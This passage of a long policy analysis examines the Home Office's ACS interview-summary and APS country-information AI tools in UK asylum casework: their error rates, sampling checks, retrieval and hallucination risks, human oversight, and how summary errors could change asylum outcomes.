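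The total number of summaries affects the margin only through a correction for samples that make up a large part of the whole. This correction multiplies the margin by the square root of (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the total. If ACS produced 70,000 summaries, the correction is 0.999, and if it produced 13,900, it is 0.993. If there had been only 2,030 summaries, the SMEs would have checked a tenth of them, and the margin would still have been 5.4 points. To reduce the margin to one point, they would have to check roughly 4,500 summaries out of 13,900, or 6,000 out of 70,000.

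A non-random sample would be a more serious problem, and checking more summaries in the same way wouldn't solve it. If the SMEs took summaries in batches, such as several from each of a few caseworkers or from the same week, those in each batch would tend to be similar. The 203 summaries might then provide no more information than 100 chosen independently, and the margin would grow to about 8 points. If the SMEs mainly picked difficult cases, the estimate itself would be wrong, and the margin wouldn't reflect that error.

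Even a perfectly random sample of 203 summaries would come to only about 50 a month, which gives a monthly margin of error of 11 or 12 percentage points. If a change to the model or the prompt raised the failure rate from 15% to 22%, the department would be unlikely to notice from one month's checks. For a nationality that makes up 5% of claims, the sample would contain about ten summaries. If two of those failed, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from 6% to 51%, so the checks can't show whether the tool performs worse for some applicants than others. The evaluation had called for this kind of monitoring during a rollout.

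Rare but serious faults are even harder to detect. If the SMEs found no summary with, say, an invented confession to a crime, the fault could still occur in up to about 1.5% of summaries. This estimate uses the statistical "rule of three", which divides three by the sample size to find the highest rate consistent with finding no cases. At 7,800 cases a month, a fault at that rate could affect more than 100 applicants every month without appearing once in the sample.

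ORG's complaint is stronger if it means that the checks catch very few faulty summaries, because that depends on the share checked. Whether the SMEs looked at 0.3% or 1.5%, at least 98 of every 100 summaries went to caseworkers without a specialist having marked them.

According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told *WIRED* that the department regularly monitors both tools and has "already committed to publishing updated evaluations on their roll out". Norris had told Parliament in April that Home Office analysts planned follow-up evaluations "in due course". The most useful things they could publish are the number of summaries ACS has produced, how the SMEs chose their 203, and what happened to the missing 19.

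## Errors in the country information search

It is fairly clear how APS, the country information tool, could mislead a caseworker, but the Home Office has published no failure rate for it. When Norris answered an MP's question about error rates in April 2026, he gave figures only for ACS. The department has reported pilot users' opinions of APS, and ministers have said that specialists tested it for a time, but the test results are not public.

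### How a query could go wrong

Suppose that a woman with two young children has fled a violent husband in the north of her country and has no family in the capital. The caseworker needs to know whether the police would protect her. The CPIN for the country, fictional in this case, contains these paragraphs:

> *3.4* Women who fear domestic violence can usually get protection from the police.
>
> *3.5* This does not apply in the northern provinces, where officers rarely act on such complaints.
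>
> *6.2* A woman can usually avoid the danger by moving to the capital. It may be unreasonable to expect this of a woman with young children and no family there.

The caseworker asks APS, "Can women who fear domestic violence get police protection?" and receives this answer:

> Women who fear domestic violence can usually get police protection (3.4). They can also avoid the danger by moving to the capital (6.2).

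Both references are real, and the note more or less supports both sentences. But the applicant falls under both exceptions, so the full note helps her claim while the answer counts against it.

The question is partly at fault because it mentions neither the north nor the children. According to Norris, APS looks for notes relevant to the query, so a vague query will tend to produce a general answer. An experienced caseworker might know that conditions vary by region in this country and ask about the north, but a new one might not. New caseworkers also find country research especially slow, according to the Home Office evaluation. Many caseworkers are new. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that people typically left the job after about 11 months. The department trained caseworkers on APS before launching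 it, but Norris confirmed that it had no standard operating procedure for using the tool.

Next, APS has to find the right text. The Home Office has not explained how APS searches, but tools of this kind commonly cut documents into short passages and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the question in the same way, then give the language model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Such a search could easily miss paragraph 3.5, which refers only to "such complaints" and never mentions women or domestic violence. If the software had separated it from 3.4, it might not look relevant to the question. The search could also bring up a passage about something similar but legally different, such as violence against women by soldiers.

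Even if the search finds all three paragraphs, the model may leave out the exceptions when it summarises them. Such omissions are serious in asylum work because the applicant needs to show only a reasonable likelihood of persecution, and may belong to the minority for whom the general statement is false. *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), a Verfassungsblog article by three scholars, argues that current AI models are poor at judging individual cases where the law sets a low threshold of probability. APS does not officially judge individual cases, but a caseworker who asks it whether a certain group is at risk will get an answer close to such a judgement.

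The answer could also be out of date. The fall of the Assad regime, for example, made much of the earlier information about the danger in Syria obsolete. A search that ranks passages by how well they match a question will not necessarily put the newest first. If the answer leaves out the note's date, the caseworker will have no reason to suspect that anything has changed.

Finally, the model could invent a claim or a reference. This is most likely when the notes do not cover the question because, as Verfassungsblog points out, developers generally build language models to risk hallucination rather than express uncertainty. Suppose the caseworker asks whether northern police protect women who belong to a particular ethnic minority, and the note never mentions that minority. The correct answer is that the note has no information on them, but the model might apply the general statement to them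 or cite a paragraph that does not exist. Supplying the model with retrieved passages makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out.

Nobody has published an example of APS doing this. In July a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman's claim, but Bot Mutiny notes that *WIRED*, which reported the case, did not say whether either tool was involved. The document could have come from another program. Tuckett found evidence that staff had inappropriately used Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, and ChatGPT in asylum interviews and decision letters.

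### What opening the full document would catch

The Home Office wrote in its evaluation that caseworkers "need to access" the full document. This requirement is its main safeguard against these errors. APS gives references, so a caseworker who tries to look up an invented one should discover that it does not exist. In the fictional case, a caseworker who opened the note at 3.4 would probably see the northern exception directly below.

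The check is much weaker if the exception is in another chapter or document. A caseworker could follow both references in an answer, find them correct, and never learn about a third passage that the search had missed. Opening an outdated note would also not show what had changed since its publication, although its date might prompt the caseworker to look for something newer.

It is also unclear how much of the note a caseworker has to read, since "access" could mean opening it at the cited paragraph or reading all of it. In another answer, Norris said that caseworkers must read "all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant", but a country note is not specific to any claimant. The pilot's time savings do not show how much users read, because they could have saved time by finding the right section faster and then reading it carefully, or by reading less.

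### Summaries of summaries

In January 2026 Open Rights Group (ORG) objected that APS produces "summaries of summaries". A CPIN's writers select and condense material from other sources, and APS condenses it again. If a CPIN omits a regional difference reported in one of its sources, APS cannot restore it. ORG also argued that the notes are slow to update, and that relying on such a narrow set of documents disadvantages people with unusual claims.

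Much of this would be true without APS. A caseworker who reads an outdated CPIN from beginning to end will be misled too, and these notes were the standard source long before the tool existed. But APS adds a second round of selection, which may remove details that help a reader judge the first. A two-sentence answer could easily omit the note's date and the fact that an important statement relies on a single source, both of which a caseworker might notice when reading the note itself. Open Rights Group went further and claimed that APS "amplifies the structural biases within CPINs". That is plausible if caseworkers who use it consult fewer other sources, but nobody has published evidence on whether they do.

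The notes receive some outside scrutiny. The chief inspector's legal remit includes the content of the country information that the Home Office compiles. For these inspections, the inspectorate convenes an expert advisory group, which commissions specialists through public tendering to review the documents. EIN reports that one inspection, published as a 158-page report, examined CPINs and responses to information requests on Afghanistan and Colombia. Such reviews can improve the material that APS works from, at least for the countries they cover. But they examine only the Home Office's documents, so APS could still leave out the exceptions in a note that reviewers had rated as excellent.

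Users in the pilot also found the range of sources too narrow. Three quarters of those surveyed said the department could develop the tool further, for example by adding more sources. The Home Office replied that it had deliberately limited the tool's functions to preserve caseworkers' autonomy and stop them from relying on it too much. More sources would help with claims that the CPINs barely cover, but they would also give the model more contradictory material to reconcile and caseworkers more to read when checking the answer.

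Verfassungsblog suggests using AI instead to identify where country information needs updating or rests on limited or questionable sources. APS could do some of this by giving the date of each note it cites and stating when the notes do not answer the question. A caseworker could easily verify both.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tested APS in two Decision Making Units between October and December 2024. The units were different from those in the ACS pilot but were also chosen because they were available. Fifty caseworkers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while 30 worked without it and logged 214. The two sets of cases had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, which makes the comparison of research times more believable. Caseworkers reported all the data themselves.

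Users reported that the tool supplied sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. This figure does not show how many answers were correct. A caseworker might record the information as insufficient when APS correctly replied that the notes did not cover a question, but as sufficient when it invented a convincing answer. A tool that made up answers could therefore score higher than one that reported gaps in the notes.

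After the pilot, 39 of the 50 users answered a survey. Of these, 79%, or about 31 people, were confident that the tool accurately represented the CPINs, and 5%, or about two people, were not. The remaining six or so presumably had no firm view. Open Rights Group reports the 5% as a share of caseworkers, which makes the answers of about two people sound like a finding about the whole workforce. The figure is also weak evidence about accuracy, because a caseworker has to compare an answer with the CPIN to know whether it is correct, and the evaluation does not report how many users did this or how often.

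Only 54% of the respondents, about 21 people, said they would continue to use the tool. Far more of them trusted its accuracy, so many of those who did not say they would continue must have had other reasons. Some said they saw no benefit over searching the CPINs directly. The evaluators also interviewed ten users.

The evaluation describes a specialist review of ACS summaries but not of APS answers. This is surprising because APS answers are much easier to test against their source documents than interview summaries are. A country specialist could write a hundred questions with known answers, including some with regional exceptions and some that the notes do not cover, and count how many APS got right.

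Open Rights Group wrote in January that a user in the APS pilot had complained of missing source references. The published evaluation attributes that complaint to ACS users and reports that APS did give references, so the group may have confused the two tools.

A later survey gives a slightly less favourable picture, although it also has problems. Tuckett reports that 95 of the 252 caseworkers who answered in the summer of 2025 had used APS, which had only just reached all units. Seventy-two respondents agreed that the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 21 disagreed and 45 took neither side. These answers cover ACS and other AI tools as well as APS. At least 28 of them came from people who had said in the same survey that they had not used any AI tool, since only 110 said they had. The inspection report described the effectiveness and reliability of APS as "varied",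 but gave no examples or figures to explain this.

### The end of testing

The department tested APS after launching it. On 13 April 2026 Norris told Parliament that subject matter experts were still testing it with the Country Policy and Information Team, and he repeated this on 28 April. According to EIN, the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing "had now ceased".

Open Rights Group's finding that there is "no quality check control" for the text APS generates therefore seems right for the period since August at the latest, but would have been too sweeping in April. The finding concerns a lack of measurement, and ORG has not counted errors in APS answers. A tool of this kind can produce the problems ORG listed in January, such as misquotation and invented citations, but nobody has publicly shown APS doing so.

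The experts may have stopped because they were satisfied with the answers. Even so, their results would apply only to the documents and the model in use at the time, because each new CPIN changes the text that APS searches and summarises.

Regular testing would be particularly valuable for APS because its errors can repeat. A faulty interview summary affects one applicant, but if the search keeps missing the exception for the northern provinces, it could give the same wrong answer in many claims from that region. Testers who found the problem once could fix it for everyone. Norris said in April that the department logs every question and can audit them, so specialists could take a random sample of real questions each month and check the tool's answers against the notes.

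The Home Office told *WIRED* that it regularly monitors both tools, which is hard to reconcile with Turley's statement unless monitoring means something other than expert testing. Norris described one mechanism, an inbox where caseworkers can report errors for correction. It should work reasonably well for broken references and obviously wrong answers, but a caseworker who never saw paragraph 3.5 would not know there was an error to report.

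## Which checks stand between an error and the decision

The Home Office relies mainly on the caseworker to catch a faulty summary. Ministers repeatedly told Parliament in 2026 that both tools keep a "human in the loop", meaning that AI helps analyse information and a person makes every decision. In April an MP asked how the department kept inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers could not use ACS to decide a claim, and that they had to read all the evidence about the applicant first. He did not mention anyone checking a summary before the caseworker opens it.

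ACS produces a summary and leaves the decision to a caseworker, who could read the summary and only skim the transcript before deciding. Norris described a rule that forbids this but did not explain how the department would know if someone broke it.

Caseworkers have to read the evidence, but Alsherif and Deen object that they do not have to check AI text against its source, so the quality of oversight depends on each individual. The lack of a required check matters less if the caseworker reads the transcript closely and decides from that. In the invented interview above, they would come across the leaflets on page 38 even if they did not notice that the summary had left them out. The risk returns when they write the decision, perhaps days later, and look back at the summary instead of the transcript.

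Many caseworkers can at least compare the summary with their memory of the interview. In Tuckett's survey, 184 of the 252 caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model. Judging by its name, this model has the same person interview the applicant and decide the claim.

The department also maintains that AI provides information that "can further inform choices", as Norris put it in June. If that information is wrong, it can also mislead the decision-maker. Yet the pilot's evaluators interviewed 11 ACS users, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions, or even could, because it did not replace any stage of the process. That reasoning is weak, because a summary can change what someone looks for in a transcript without replacing the transcript, and people often don't notice such an influence.

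### Can a caseworker save 23 minutes and still read everything?

Illingworth argues that the pilot's 23-minute saving in reviewing transcripts exists only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record". If he is right, the department cannot claim both the full saving and a complete reading of every transcript.

The figures do not quite prove that conclusion. If the 23 minutes saved was 32% of the usual time, the comparison group spent about 72 minutes on a transcript and ACS users about 49. Interviews often last around two hours. With an interpreter repeating everything, that might produce about 9,000 words of transcript, which takes about 38 minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. ACS users therefore had time to read a transcript of that length once in full and look at the summary.

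The comparison group presumably spent its extra time rereading passages, taking notes and working out what the claim was about. A summary could shorten that work even if users still read every page. Consistent with this, users told the Home Office evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory and helped them understand the basis of the claim.

A long transcript of 50 pages, at 300 words a page, would take just over an hour to read, so anyone who finished in 49 minutes either read fast or skipped something. The evaluation gives only an average, based on times caseworkers logged themselves, and does not show whether they saved more time on long interviews, where a summary has to leave out the most.

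Even if a summary saves time only by reducing rereading, it can lead a caseworker to miss the significance of a detail. The remark about leaflets may seem unimportant on a first reading, and a caseworker may see what it means only when they return to the account of the second detention. They have less reason to return if the summary already seems to explain the detention.

### How well people notice a machine's mistakes

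The Home Office has not published a test of whether caseworkers notice faulty summaries. The pilot could hardly have tested this, because specialists removed the summaries they judged faulty before caseworkers saw them. Experiments in other professions suggest the department should not assume that caseworkers notice such faults.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues gave business consultants a problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Solving it required combining figures in a spreadsheet with details from interview notes. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had it. The consultants had the notes, just as caseworkers have the transcript, but they were asking the model to help solve a problem, which invites more reliance than a summary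 does.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%.

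A transcript isn't ambiguous in the way a scan can be, so a caseworker who checks the transcript for the hospital will see that it isn't there. Caseworkers may therefore be better than the radiologists at catching fabrications if they check, but many caseworkers are new to the job.

Caseworkers also have little time to check. In Tuckett's survey, 211 of the 252 caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and five said quality. About 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The survey predates the ACS rollout, but a caseworker behind on a target has a reason to trust the shorter document.

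The department could measure the problem directly by giving caseworkers summaries with planted errors and counting how many of the errors reach draft decisions.

### Monthly checks on decisions

Specialists in the Decision Making Units also assess the quality of a sample of finished decisions every month and record the results in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assessment system. They aim to sample 2% of decisions, down from an earlier target of 3.5%, and 2% of interviews.

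Each decision gets a score from 1 to 5. According to Tuckett, scores of 1 and 2 mean only minor errors, and a 3 means a significant error, such as a serious omission. A 4 means an error bad enough to fail the decision, though the outcome was probably right. A 5 usually means the outcome was probably wrong. Inspectors counted 3,040 sampled decisions in the year to October 2025, of which 54% were satisfactory, 40% were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome. The Home Office calculated that 62% were satisfactory, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

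These results predate the general use of ACS, so most of the errors in them did not come from AI summaries. Inspectors who read case files found that caseworkers had explored important facts inadequately and assessed them poorly. A good summary might help such caseworkers, but they are also supposed to notice when a summary is bad.

According to Illingworth, Norris pointed in June to the monthly check on whether caseworkers read all the evidence, and six weeks later his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the check does not cover the summary. It could still catch some effects of a faulty summary. In the invented case, an assessor who compared the transcript with the decision letter could see that the letter ignored the leaflets and mark this as a significant error. But if the assessor only confirmed that the letter referred to the interview, they would miss the omission.

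At a sampling rate of 2%, specialists would examine only about two of every 100 decisions that relied on a faulty summary. An assessor who never saw the summary also couldn't tell whether it had left out the leaflets or the caseworker had overlooked them, so the department would not learn that it needed to fix the tool.

Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the assessors' work every two months, but some units were not doing so. Where reviews did take place in the year to October 2025, only 38% of the assessments of decisions were satisfactory.

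In the pilot, decision quality was similar with and without ACS, and the assessors did not link any unsatisfactory decision to the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that specialists had already approved, but it cannot show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one. The comparison was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The Home Office evaluation does not report how many decisions the assessors checked. Even if they checked every logged case, and about half the decisions were satisfactory, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups.

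Open Rights Group (ORG) finds "no quality assurance" for the summaries, although SMEs score some of them each month. The limits of this monthly check help to explain the finding. The scores measure how the tool performs, but no specialist has to approve a summary before a caseworker uses it, and the mandatory check on decisions doesn't cover the summaries. ORG is right if quality assurance means routinely stopping faulty summaries before they are used, but its wording is too sweeping because sampling is also a form of quality assurance. The department's sampling would be easier to defend if it were clear what happens after an SME fails a summary, including whether anyone warns the caseworker or reviews the decision.

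### Seven reports to the inbox

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, as they can with APS errors. Norris told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that the department was still setting out these arrangements for ACS, which had become operational the day before. Illingworth, citing a freedom of information response, writes that the inbox received seven reports in four months.

That is far fewer than you would expect from the SMEs' results. The lower of the two estimates above was about 2,000 faulty summaries in three months, or nearly 300 for each report. Even if caseworkers used ACS in only one case in ten, there would be nearly 30 faulty summaries for each report. Illingworth reasonably concludes that the number of reports is better evidence of how well the inbox picks up errors than of how accurate the summaries are.

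A caseworker who notices a wrong date can just use the right one, whereas reporting the error takes time and does nothing for their targets. Tuckett's inspectors often heard that managers dismissed or ignored staff concerns about stress and targets, which would give staff little encouragement to raise other problems. The department could get an error rate by requiring caseworkers to answer a short question about the summary whenever they finish a case.

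### What training caseworkers received

Norris said that, besides the training caseworkers received on APS, everyone in the department had to complete a learning package called "AI for all" in 2025. He did not mention training on ACS in his answer, which was dated two weeks before ACS became operational. Alsherif and Deen criticised him for citing a generic package without saying what it covered, how long it was or how the department assessed what people had learned.

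A general course can teach caseworkers that language models sometimes invent things, but not what ACS in particular tends to leave out. Real examples of faulty summaries would teach that better, and the department has dozens from the pilot and the SMEs' checks.

Open Rights Group says officials gave contradictory answers about caseworkers' training, the maturity of the tools and the testing. EIN's article on the full report does not quote the conflicting statements about training, so it is hard to judge how serious the conflict is.

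The parliamentary record looks confused about how far the development of ACS had got. On 20 April, Norris said in a single answer that the department had not yet rolled it out and that it was one of two tools "in use in asylum casework currently". The next day he described it as "still in development and testing". A staged launch could reconcile these statements. Even so, with ACS still in development on 21 April, the department had little time to train caseworkers on the finished version before the 27th.

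Tuckett reports that managers blamed staff's lack of awareness of APS on its launch clashing with the rollout of Copilot, which caseworkers are not allowed to use for interviews or decisions. In the survey, 38 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS in their interviews or decisions. Clear instructions about which tools they may use, and for what, would be a sensible minimum.

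### Audits, inspections and evaluations

An MP asked in March 2026 whether anyone had conducted or planned an independent audit. Norris listed internal measures in reply, including training, user testing, the pilot evaluations and the inbox. According to Illingworth, the department has since said it is not planning an audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

An audit can indeed go out of date quickly if the department changes the model or the prompt. But caseworkers are using the current version on real claims. An auditor could also examine things that change less often, such as how the SMEs choose their sample and whether a summary that omits the most important fact should be able to pass. Open Rights Group has called for an audit of both tools in live use.

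The borders inspectorate has published very little about the tools. Tuckett's report of June 2026 has one paragraph on AI, which describes its use in asylum casework as "in its infancy". Inspectors gathered evidence between June and December 2025 and sent the report to the Home Secretary on 5 March 2026, more than seven weeks before ACS became operational. Only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used ACS, and none of the report's three recommendations concerns AI.

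ORG's statement that the tools have not been independently inspected is therefore correct for ACS. For APS, inspectors collected staff opinions but did not report testing its answers. The chief inspector already has the legal power to examine how the department makes asylum decisions, and that power would cover both tools.

The department's own evaluators recommended a full evaluation after deployment. Illingworth wrote in late October that the Home Office had published an evaluation of the pilot but not of the rollout. Norris had said that updated equality assessments would follow once ACS was fully operational, but the Home Office had not published those either. The only published evaluation of either tool still describes the 2024 pilots.

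### Did the tools slow decisions down?

ORG also questioned whether the tools had made the department more efficient. According to EIN, besides the 42% fall in monthly decisions, ORG found that the mean time between the substantive interview and the decision had risen by 29%.

Ministers can't easily use these figures to show that the tools are working. The figures also don't show that the tools caused the slowdown, because much besides the software changed between the two periods they compare. The queue was much shorter by 2026, and the department may have slowed down deliberately after inspectors urged it to give quality the same weight as productivity.

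Staffing changes alone could affect the monthly number of decisions more than the tools do. If the pilots' savings held for every case, ACS and APS together would save an hour per case, or about 7,800 hours a month at the average rate of decisions estimated above. That is the work of roughly 55 full-time caseworkers. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, more than 60 a month. The department recruited others, but new caseworkers are slower, so the number of decisions could rise or fall substantially even if the tools had no effect.

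The increase in waiting time is even harder to interpret, because a few old cases can raise an average sharply. Suppose the department decides ten cases, each 100 days after the interview. If one had waited 390 days instead, the mean would rise by 29%, to 129 days, although the other nine took no longer. The average can therefore rise because officials are making progress on the oldest cases in a queue. A tool that saves 23 minutes of reading could do little to shorten a wait of weeks or months anyway.

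In Tuckett's survey, 55 caseworkers said the AI tools they had used made them more productive, 38 said the tools did not, and 44 took neither side. Most of those who had used an approved tool had used only APS, so the survey provides little evidence about ACS.

The department could have measured the effect by giving ACS to some units a few months before the others and comparing their results. Instead, it made the tool available to all caseworkers at once, so there is no comparison group.

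The longer wait, whatever its cause, weakens the main safeguard. A caseworker who decides a claim soon after conducting the interview may remember that the applicant never mentioned a hospital, but after several months they are more likely to need the summary to recall what the applicant said.

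## How an error could change the outcome of a claim

A caseworker who trusts a faulty summary can still reach the right decision, because much of what an applicant says in an interview doesn't affect the result. The caseworker has to decide whether the account is credible, whether the harm the applicant fears amounts to persecution, whether their home country would protect them, and whether they could live safely in another part of it. An error can change the outcome if one of those answers depends on a fact the tool got wrong.

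An applicant generally has to succeed on all four questions, so a single error against them can lead the caseworker to refuse an otherwise strong claim. An error in their favour usually helps with only one question, and they still have to succeed on the other three.

### Whether the account is credible

Refugees seldom leave home with papers that prove what happened to them. Sweeney, in *Credibility, Proof and Refugee Law*, observes that a lot therefore depends on what applicants say and how they say it. Under the Home Office's guidance for recent claims, *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), caseworkers consider how detailed and specific the account is, and whether it is plausible and consistent with itself and with outside evidence.

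Even an accurate summary removes detail. Someone who spent nine days in a cell may remember that the light never went off or that the guards called him by his brother's name, and these details can persuade a caseworker that he was there. ACS has to drop most of them to keep the summary short. A caseworker who judged the level of detail from the summary would find almost every applicant's account vague.

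A changed date can create an inconsistency. In the invented interview above, the applicant places his second detention "after the election, maybe June 2022, I am not sure". Suppose the election took place in July. He has the order of events right and only the month wrong, as anyone reading the transcript could see. But the merged summary gives June 2022 as fact and leaves out the election. A caseworker who looks up the country's recent history might find that the security service began arresting opposition supporters after the July vote, and conclude that the applicant's story doesn't fit.

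ACS works from a finished transcript, so nobody will have asked the applicant about a contradiction that the tool created. He might first learn of it from the refusal letter.

What an applicant says about dates can count against them. The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-005201* concerns an Iraqi man who said that a woman's father and brothers had assaulted and threatened him after he asked to marry her. The First-tier Tribunal found his evidence contradictory, partly because of what he had said about when he first met her. A summary could easily get that kind of date wrong, although neither tool could have caused the finding in this case because the Home Office refused his claim in December 2023, before the pilots began.

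Inconsistencies can also count against an applicant cumulatively. Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes an appeal in August 2026 by a self-represented 21-year-old supporter of the HDP, a pro-Kurdish party in Turkey. The judge dismissed the appeal because several unresolved inconsistencies were material when taken together. If an applicant's account already contains real inconsistencies, a small mistake by ACS could be enough to defeat the claim.

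Decision-makers differ in how much inconsistency they accept. One caseworker might refuse a claim over a difference of a month that another might ignore. Sweeney points out that the usual checks don't specify how consistent an account has to be. The UN Committee Against Torture warned in *Alan v Switzerland* that victims of torture can seldom give a completely accurate account. In *KB & AH*, a 2017 case summarised by Refworld, the Upper Tribunal called the Home Office's indicators a helpful framework but attached important caveats. In their guide to asylum appeals, Pickup and Nollet list discrepancies from Home Office interviews among the standard subjects of dispute.

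A small loss of credibility is more likely to change the outcome under the first half of the 2022 Act's test, which is stricter. An applicant passes this half if the caseworker is 55% convinced that they really fear persecution, and fails at 45%. The standard for future danger is lower, so a claim can more easily succeed despite a missing fact. UK Visas and Immigration's *Assessing credibility and refugee status* provides separate guidance for claims lodged before 28 June 2022, which follow the lower standard throughout.

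### Whether the harm counts as persecution

To count as persecution under the 2022 Act, harm has to be serious enough, by its nature or through repetition, to be a severe violation of a basic human right. Several lesser measures can also amount to persecution when taken together. If a summary omits one of them, the rest may look like mere harassment.

Suppose a journalist says the police held her for a few hours on four occasions, and that the last time, an officer told her they would come for her son if she published another article. A summary might read, "Police briefly detained the applicant several times." This is accurate but leaves out the threat, which is the most serious thing that happened to her and the best evidence of what she would face if she went back to her job.

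The applicant also has to show that the persecution has a Convention reason, such as political opinion. In the invented interview, leaving out the leaflets might not harm the claim if the authorities still saw the whole family as opponents, because a caseworker could accept that they were punishing the applicant for his brother's politics. But if the brother had since died, the caseworker might think the authorities had lost interest in the applicant, and the leaflets would be the main evidence that they hadn't.

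### Whether the state protects, and whether moving would help

If the state is the persecutor, its police will not help the applicant, and moving to another city seldom will. If the danger comes from a private person or group, the caseworker has to consider whether the police could protect the applicant and whether the applicant would be safe in another city. In the invented interview, only the neighbour's remark connects the men in ordinary clothes with the security service, and the summary that mentions a hospital leaves that remark out. A caseworker who relied on that summary could take the men for a criminal gang and refuse the claim on the grounds that the applicant should have gone to the police.

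A summary that mentions a report to the police but omits their response can be more misleading than one that leaves out the police entirely. Solicitors Journal's *AM and another v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes an Iraqi woman whose cousin threatened her after a broken arranged marriage. He came to the family home with armed men, and someone pointed a gun at her and her daughter. The family reported the threats, but the police declined to act because of the cousin's political connections. A summary stating only that they "reported the threats to the police" would be true but would suggest that protection was available.

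In the same case, the First-tier Tribunal disbelieved her mainly because she had not claimed asylum in France on the way, and the Court of Appeal later allowed her appeal because of errors in the reasoning about her credibility. An applicant's reason for not claiming in France can therefore matter a great deal, but it might take up only two lines of a transcript, and a summary could easily omit it.

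Whether an applicant can relocate within their country depends on their circumstances as well as on local conditions. In the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2025-005810*, a Pakistani woman who feared her husband and his family obtained permission to appeal because a judge had arguably failed to consider her answers to nine interview questions about her in-laws' links. Those answers could affect the finding on relocation, because if her in-laws have contacts in other cities, they may be able to find her there. Any omission in that case was the judge's, but a caseworker who read a summary without those answers could make the same mistake.

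The mother from the north in the APS example above could lose in a similar way. That answer left out the exceptions about the northern police and about moving with young children, which were the two arguments she could have won on.

Even a correct answer from APS can mislead a caseworker if the applicant's circumstances are unusual. Solicitors Journal's *Home Secretary v CP* reports a Court of Appeal judgment from July 2026 about a Jamaican man. The 2024 CPIN's general findings concerned danger in Kingston and Westmoreland, but a letter from Jamaica's Ministry of National Security recorded a high probability of harm to this man and his family without limiting it to those areas. APS searches general country documents, so it would not find such a letter, and the caseworker would have to notice it in the applicant's own evidence.

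A fact that has little to do with the applicant's main account can decide a claim. Church Court Chambers' *Lucia Coerman secures Humanitarian Protection for Iraqi appellant in asylum appeal* describes a man who won protection even though the tribunal rejected his account of a land dispute. He won because the tribunal accepted that he had lost touch with his parents and had no identity documents. Without documents he would have had serious difficulty travelling inside Iraq or getting essential services. A model summarising his interview would naturally focus on the land dispute and might not mention that he had no documents.

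### Errors that help the applicant

Some errors could favour the applicant. The invented hospital could help the man with the burns if the caseworker took the treatment there as evidence for his story. Dropping "my neighbour said" makes him sound surer than he was, and merging two conflicting accounts can hide a real contradiction. APS could present old information about a danger that has passed. A summary could omit evidence of a serious crime that should bar someone from refugee status.

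Nobody has published evidence on whether the errors help or harm applicants more often. Harm seems more likely, because applicants have to establish their claims and most of what they say in the interview is meant to support them. A tool that lost facts at random would therefore mostly lose helpful ones. But omissions could also help an applicant, because a shorter account contains fewer details that could contradict each other. Errors in an applicant's favour are harder to discover, since someone granted refugee status has no reason to appeal. A wrongful refusal is far more serious than a wrongful grant, because it can send a person back to the people who tortured them.

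### What the pilots showed about decisions

The best evidence that the tools do not harm decisions comes from the 2024 pilots. In the APS pilot, as in the ACS pilot described above, similar shares of decisions in a dip sample (a small selection chosen for checking) passed the quality review with and without the tool. The Home Office reports that reviewers attributed none of the failed decisions in the ACS pilot to the tool, but it does not report this for APS. It also found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in the ACS pilot, and similar outcomes across nationalities and types of claim in the APS pilot.

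The ACS result covers only cases with summaries that specialists had already approved. The size of the reviewed sample is unpublished and may have been very small. If reviewers checked 3.5% of decisions, the department's former target for routine checks, they would have looked at about 12 decisions by ACS users and three by the comparison group, though they may well have checked more for the pilot.

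Even a much larger sample would probably have missed a modest effect, because so many decisions were already failing. Housing Rights, citing the legal website Free Movement, reports that the share passing the department's internal checks fell from 72% in 2022/23 to 52% in 2023/24. If ACS had caused three more decisions in every hundred to fail, the evaluators would have needed about 4,400 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is roughly 13 times the number of cases that ACS users logged.

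The APS pilot was a fairer test in that the evaluation does not mention anyone removing bad answers first, and the groups were closer in size. But even if reviewers had checked every logged case, chance alone could have produced a gap of about nine percentage points.

Similar outcomes are weaker evidence than similar quality, because a tool that caused three wrongful refusals and three wrongful grants would leave the overall grant rate unchanged. The ACS groups were also too small to reveal a problem that affected one small nationality. Verfassungsblog argues that asylum decisions vary so much between decision-makers that there is no reliable set of correct answers to compare an AI tool with.

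### The Moroccan woman and the missing note

A case from July 2026 shows how a false source can affect a claim. A Moroccan woman sought asylum in the UK with her child. She said she had fled rape, serious violence and a forced marriage that began when she was a minor. She feared that her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned.

The Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the refusal letter cited a July 2021 CPIN as showing that Morocco offered sufficient protection to women in her circumstances. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026) reports that the first judge to hear her appeal also relied on the reference and dismissed the case.

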